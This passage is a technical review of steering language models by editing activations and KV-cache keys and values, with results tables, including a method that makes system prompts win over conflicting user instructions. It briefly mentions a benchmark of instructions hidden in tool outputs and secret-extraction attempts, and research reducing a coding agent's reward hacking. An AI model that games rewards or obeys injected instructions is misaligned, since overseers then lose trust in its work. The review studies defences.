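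The push on the queries is also likely to be weak, because a vector that moves queries and values together must stay within the limit for values, which is much lower than the limit for queries. Suppose a push at that lower limit raises one token's score by 0.2 relative to another's. If the two tokens started with equal attention, their weights become 0.55 and 0.45. A push five times as strong, which is often possible when only the queries are steered, would make them 0.73 and 0.27.

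Strengthening the whole vector to get the larger shift would make the model's predictions substantially worse. In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, the increase in prediction error grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. In that range, making the vector five times as strong makes the increase in error 25 times as large.

The effect of query steering may also depend on the behaviour. Query steering helped most when the prompt listed the possible answers, but a refusal needs little information from the prompt except that the request is objectionable, and the steering vector supplies that signal. Torop and colleagues did not test refusal, and the refusal researchers did not steer queries separately, so adding refusal vectors to the queries alone would provide the missing direct comparison.

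The refusal results also cover only one behaviour, in models of at most 8 billion parameters, each steered at a single layer. The researchers chose the layer where the difference in means worked best and did not repeat the analysis at other depths. The route must depend on depth to some extent, since a vector added after the last layer can't pass through attention.

Attention weights carried almost the entire effect of steering in another kind of model, one that passes its activations through the same layers several times. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested Ouro 2.6B, a model of this kind, on sentences about people handing on a letter. The model had to name the holder after eight transfers, and steering raised its score from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the steered run's attention weights into the unsteered run, at 16 heads in the last pass, gave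 248 correct answers. Copying only the values gave none.

This task depends on attention finding the right sentence in the prompt. Wu, Hu and Zhang's edit was also more flexible than a steering vector. They trained a linear map that transforms each token's activation. The map can shift different tokens' keys by different amounts, so it can change attention through the keys as well as the queries.

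## Editing keys and values already in the cache

Much of the refusal vector's effect passed through the values that later tokens read. A model stores those values and the matching keys in its KV cache, so code can also edit them there just once, after the model processes the prompt and before it generates a response.

### What a single edit changes

Changing a token's stored value at layer 10 doesn't change its entries at layer 11, because the model has already computed them. The edit has an effect only when a later token attends to the edited one.

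Suppose code adds cs to one head's stored value for token j, where s is a steering vector and c its strength. A later token that gives token j the attention weight wⱼ gets the head output

Σ wᵢuᵢ + wⱼcs.

With c = 6, a token that gives j an attention weight of 0.2 receives a shift of 1.2s, and one that gives it 0.05 receives 0.3s. Adding the same vector to every value would shift both by 6s. Editing only one value therefore requires a larger strength, and the direct effect fades when later tokens stop attending to j. But each token that attends to j also passes the change on, through its own keys and values at later layers and through its effect on the word the model generates next.

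*When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) traced the effect of an edit through the cache. Huang and Liu asked Qwen3 4B for a number from 1 to 30 and changed one MLP neuron at the last token before the answer, which moved the answer from 17 to 15. Both answers start with the digit 1, and the edit had ended before the model processed that digit, so only stored keys and values could carry its effect to the second digit. In the two layers that mattered most, swapping both keys and values between the edited and unedited runs reproduced about 68% of the change in the model's preference between 7 and 5. Swapping only the values reproduced 54%, and swapping only the keys reproduced 14%. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit had switched its answer, and the switch was easier because 17 and 15 were nearly tied. The result therefore shows how an effect can travel, but not how often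 such an edit changes an answer.

### A reasoning style from one edited token

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) used a single cache edit to make small models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts that give several examples and end in the same question. The examples in the positive prompt include reasoning written by GPT-4o, while those in the negative prompt give only answers. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean last-token keys of the positive and negative prompts as a key vector, and computed a value vector from the values in the same way.

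To steer a new prompt, they run the model on it and add both vectors, each with its own strength, to the last token's cached keys and values at every layer. The model would normally choose its first word while processing that token, before the cache can be edited, so they append a neutral token, such as a line break, that attends to the edited entries.

The table gives the average accuracy of six models, with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters, when the most likely token is always chosen. Ordinary steering adds a difference-in-means vector to the activations of every generated token at one middle layer.

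| Method | ARC (science) | GSM8K (maths) | CommonsenseQA | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 65.9% |
| "Let's think step by step" in the prompt | 61.1% | 50.9% | 56.3% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary steering | 60.6% | 49.6% | 55.2% | 66.3% |
| Cache steering | 62.6% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 67.5% |

Over all four datasets, cache steering gained 1.3 points, about as much as adding the sentence to the prompt. It beat ordinary steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, but Belitsky and colleagues tuned the number of prompt pairs and examples only for cache steering. The gain was less reliable when the models sampled their answers at random, with cache steering beating the unsteered model in only 14 of 24 combinations. In Llama 3.1 70B, cache steering raised accuracy on a set of competition maths problems from 66.2% to 73.6%.

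The edit changed the form of the answers much more than their accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ARC questions grew from 178 tokens to 315 on average. On GSM8K, where the models already showed their working, its answers grew only from 185 tokens to 207, which may explain why accuracy there did not change.

Vectors made from reasoning in a particular style also transferred that style. When a model with 360 million parameters was steered towards numbered steps, 95% of its answers used them. The rate was also 95% for if-then chains and 90% for analogies, but only 35% for a "strategy, then solution" format and 15% for a format with bracketed premises.

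### Whether one edit avoids accumulation

Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing the cache is more stable than ordinary steering. Changes to the residual stream can build up across layers and tokens. Cached keys and values no longer pass through the network, so in their view, edits to them at every layer don't compound.

An edited token's cache entries at different layers can't affect each other, but their effects add up in the tokens that read them. A new token picks up a shift from the edited value at layer 1, another at layer 2 and so on, and these shifts accumulate in its residual stream. Cache editing differs from ordinary activation steering in that attention weights scale each shift down and no steering vector is added directly to new tokens.

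On ARC with Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of 6 and declined gently, falling below 52% beyond 8. This drop is still larger than the method's gain on this model and dataset. A single edit can also cause collapse. With the "strategy" vector, half of the answers repeated the word "Strategy:" in a loop, which Belitsky and colleagues attribute to a strength they had not tuned for that style.

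### Why the end of the prompt is a good place to edit

The last tokens of a chat prompt are usually formatting that marks the start of the assistant's turn. They are the same in every conversation, so they are a natural place for a model to store what kind of answer should follow.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models on 12 behaviours, then had each original model generate its answer using the fine-tuned version's cache. Habits such as always answering in German transferred well, but abilities such as extracting records from text mostly did not. For tendencies such as giving harmful advice, including the last prompt token in the transferred cache made a large difference. These swaps replaced many entries at once, so they don't show that editing one token's entries is enough to transfer a behaviour. The results fit those of Belitsky and colleagues, whose edit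 changed how the models wrote more than which problems they could solve.

A related method edits the residual stream only at a few prompt tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that vectors trained for this method steered models towards concepts better than vectors added to the whole sequence. They attribute the effect mainly to the resulting changes in the cache.

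Whether it is better to steer the prompt or the generated tokens seems to depend on the behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested a vector that made a model act more independently and ask the user fewer questions. The vector reduced asking by 0.76 standard deviations when applied throughout and by 0.64 when applied only while the model read the prompt. It had no reliable effect when applied only to generated tokens. But Meek and colleagues nearly eliminated reward hacking by editing only generated reasoning. The decision to ask a question may be fixed once the model has read the request, while a coding agent's decision to cheat comes much later. The model in the first experiment also carries information forward in recurrent layers, so its cache accounts for only part of the effect.

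### Why a key edit matters here

Adding the same vector to every key changes nothing in a model without rotary position encoding, because all the scores rise together. An edit to one stored key has no such cancellation. If code adds g to the key of token j, a query q gives that token a score higher by q·g/√128, and the other scores stay the same. The ratio of its weight to any other token's weight is multiplied by

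exp(q·g/√128).

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and code edits only the second token's key.

| Change in the second score | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| +1 | 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| +4 | 2, 5 | 0.05, 0.95 |

Editing every key of the prompt would still change attention, because the tokens the model writes afterwards bring unedited keys.

The table also shows that making a key edit four times as strong can put nearly all the attention on one token, whereas the same increase in a value edit makes the shift in head output four times as large, as long as attention stays the same. The effect of a key edit also depends on the query q, so the same edit can make some later tokens attend more to the edited position and others attend less.

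### Rotated keys and unrotated values

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, tried to make Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B write more careful code by editing the cache. The steering vectors came from the differences within 30 pairs of code examples. The examples in each pair had the same structure and variable names, but only one had error handling. Adding the vectors to both keys and values at strength 1 left only 27% of the outputs syntactically valid. When only the values were edited at the same strength, all of the outputs were valid.

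Pustovit's explanation is rotary position encoding, because the cache holds rotated keys but unrotated values. Suppose the rotation is 60 degrees per position and two tokens have the same unrotated key, (1, 0). At positions 0 and 1, the stored keys are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0.5, −0.87), a vector as long as the keys themselves, even though the unrotated keys are identical. If the two tokens had identical values, the difference between their stored values would be zero.

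The same problem may have affected the key vectors of Belitsky and colleagues. Their positive prompts contain written-out reasoning and are longer than the negative ones, so the last tokens sit at different positions. If they took the keys from the cache after rotation, the key vector would reflect the difference in position as well as the difference in reasoning. When they tuned the strengths for each model and dataset, the best key strength was almost always zero, so their main results come from editing values.

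Rotation makes it misleading to subtract keys from different positions, but keys can still be edited. One could subtract keys at matching positions, or undo the rotation before subtracting and apply the correct rotation afterwards. *Memory Inception* (2026) accounts for rotation when it adds new keys and values to the cache as hidden reminders. Pustovit did not test a key edit that corrects for rotation, so some of the damage could come from the exponential effect of key edits on attention rather than from rotation.

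Multiplying a key by a number avoids the problem, since rotating and rescaling give the same result in either order. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) enlarge the stored keys of the instruction's tokens. This multiplies those tokens' attention scores, so it increases attention to a token only if its score is positive. The method compares the steered and unsteered predictions at every step. If the steered token is too unlikely under the unsteered model, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again, so it is no longer a single edit. Average performance on three groups of instruction-following tests rose from 70.0% to 76.5%. Kang and Kim report that enlarging keys worked better than enlarging values.

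### Value edits by strength and by layer

Pustovit left the keys unchanged, increased the strength of the value edit, and scored the outputs on 15 coding tasks from 0 to 9 for defensive programming. Each cell gives the average score, then the share of valid outputs.

| Strength | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 / 100% | 1.47 / 100% |
| 1 | 1.13 / 100% | 2.00 / 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 / 100% | 2.47 / 100% |
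| 2 | 1.93 / 100% | 2.33 / 100% |
| 3 | 0.40 / 20% | 1.93 / 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 / 27% | 1.33 / 93% |
| Instructions in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

In both models, the edit at its best strength produced 43% of the improvement that text in the prompt produced. Qwen went from its best result to collapse as the strength increased from 2 to 3, which is further evidence that some models tolerate only a narrow range of cache edit strengths.

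Pustovit then applied the best strength to one third of the layers at a time.

| Layers edited | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| First third | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 |
| Last third | 0.67 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 |

Editing only the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing all of them in Qwen, and gave 80% of the full improvement in Llama. Editing the late layers contributed almost nothing, even though new tokens attend to the cached values in those layers just as directly.

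With only 15 tasks, small differences in these scores mean little. When Pustovit steered towards defensive code again as part of a test of combined vectors, Qwen's score at strength 2 fell from 1.93 to 1.27, and Llama's score at strength 1.5 fell from 2.47 to 1.87. Both changes are larger than the 0.20 difference between steering Llama's middle layers and steering all its layers. The advantage of the middle third over the last third is more convincing because it is larger and appeared in both models.

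### Rescaling values so that one instruction wins

Developers want a system prompt to override a conflicting user request, but models often follow the user. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* introduces *V-Steer*, which rescales cached values at selected attention heads and needs no steering vector. It multiplies the values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user instruction by 0.25.

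If mᵢ is the multiplier for token i, the head output becomes

Σ wᵢ(mᵢuᵢ) = Σ (wᵢmᵢ)uᵢ.

The head therefore produces the same output as if its attention weights had been multiplied by mᵢ, though the new weights no longer sum to one. Suppose a head gives the system instruction a weight of 0.2, the user instruction 0.5 and everything else 0.3.

| Edit | System | User | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
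| None | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Rescale values | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.30 | 1.125 |
| Rescale attention, then normalise | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1 |

The system-to-user ratio is the same in the last two rows. Rescaling attention also reduces the contribution of the other tokens in this case, while rescaling the values leaves it unchanged.

One test used pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2.5 7B followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time. V-Steer raised this to 70 to 92%. When the system prompt instead told the model that it must always follow the constraint, the rate was at most 32%. Directly rescaling attention gave rates of 58 to 79%, lower than V-Steer in every setting.

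On a broader benchmark that also includes instructions hidden in tool outputs and attempts to extract secrets, V-Steer raised Llama 3.1 8B's average from 11.3% to 38.3%. The model scored 55.6% when the instructions agreed, so the edit recovered only part of the performance lost to conflicting instructions.

### Choosing heads by their direct contribution

V-Steer selects heads from a single pass over the prompt. It takes the token the model is about to write first, and the direction r in the residual stream that raises that token's score. If O is a head's output matrix, the head's direct contribution from token i is

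wᵢ(uᵢO)·r.

V-Steer sums these contributions separately for the system instruction and the user instruction, and selects the head if the user instruction's total is larger. For example, suppose a model is about to answer in French against the system prompt. V-Steer would select a head through which the user instruction adds 0.8 to the first French word's score and the system instruction adds 0.1. In models where several heads share each value, V-Steer edits the shared value if it selects any of those heads.

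Like the score in COMPASS, this formula leaves out what later layers do with the head's output, so the researchers compared it with a gradient-based score that includes later layers and with three other choices of heads. The table gives the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that followed the system prompt. Its columns cover short and detailed instructions in each of two prompt formats, one of which repeats the task in both messages. Collapse means a five-word sequence appeared more than twice.

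| Heads edited | Short | Detailed | Short, task repeated | Detailed, task repeated | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 7.3% | |
| Direct contribution | 83.5% | 79.8% | 85.6% | 79.2% | 0.02% |
| Gradient-based | 83.8% | 80.8% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 81.2% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 0.29% |
| Random half | 58.6% | 59.6% | 69.2% | 58.8% | 0.35% |
| All except those selected | 5.4% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.8% | 0.38% |

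Editing only the heads that V-Steer rejected did almost nothing, which is strong evidence that the selected heads are responsible for the effect. The random control is harder to interpret because it edited half of all heads, regardless of how many V-Steer selected.

Editing all heads worked as well as editing only the selected ones, so selection isn't needed to make the model follow the system prompt over conflicting instructions. The measured benefit of selecting heads is fewer collapsed answers, about 2 in 10,000 instead of 29.

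### Speed and side effects

V-Steer edits the cache once, so it barely slows generation. Llama 3.1 8B took 10.4 milliseconds per token with V-Steer, compared with 10.3 without steering. Rescaling attention took 24.7 milliseconds per token. Fast attention software never writes out the full set of attention weights, so editing them requires slower code at every step.

Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token for cache steering and about 15 for ordinary steering. Adding one vector to the residual stream takes very little arithmetic, so much of that gap probably comes from the software that intercepts the layer, and a more efficient implementation might narrow it.

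Editing the cache can damage the model's other abilities. MMLU's exam questions contain no conflicting instructions for V-Steer to find, so the researchers tested a cruder version that strengthens the whole system message and weakens the whole user message. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 66.1% to 57.6%. When they weakened the user message less, the score was 64.2%, and the model still followed the system prompt in 60.6% of conflicts.

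Pustovit found a similar trade-off when a cache supplied facts for answering questions and editing its values made the style more formal. Up to a strength of 0.7, Qwen's accuracy stayed at about 72%, but its style changed only slightly. At strength 2, which had worked best for code, accuracy fell to 40.5%.
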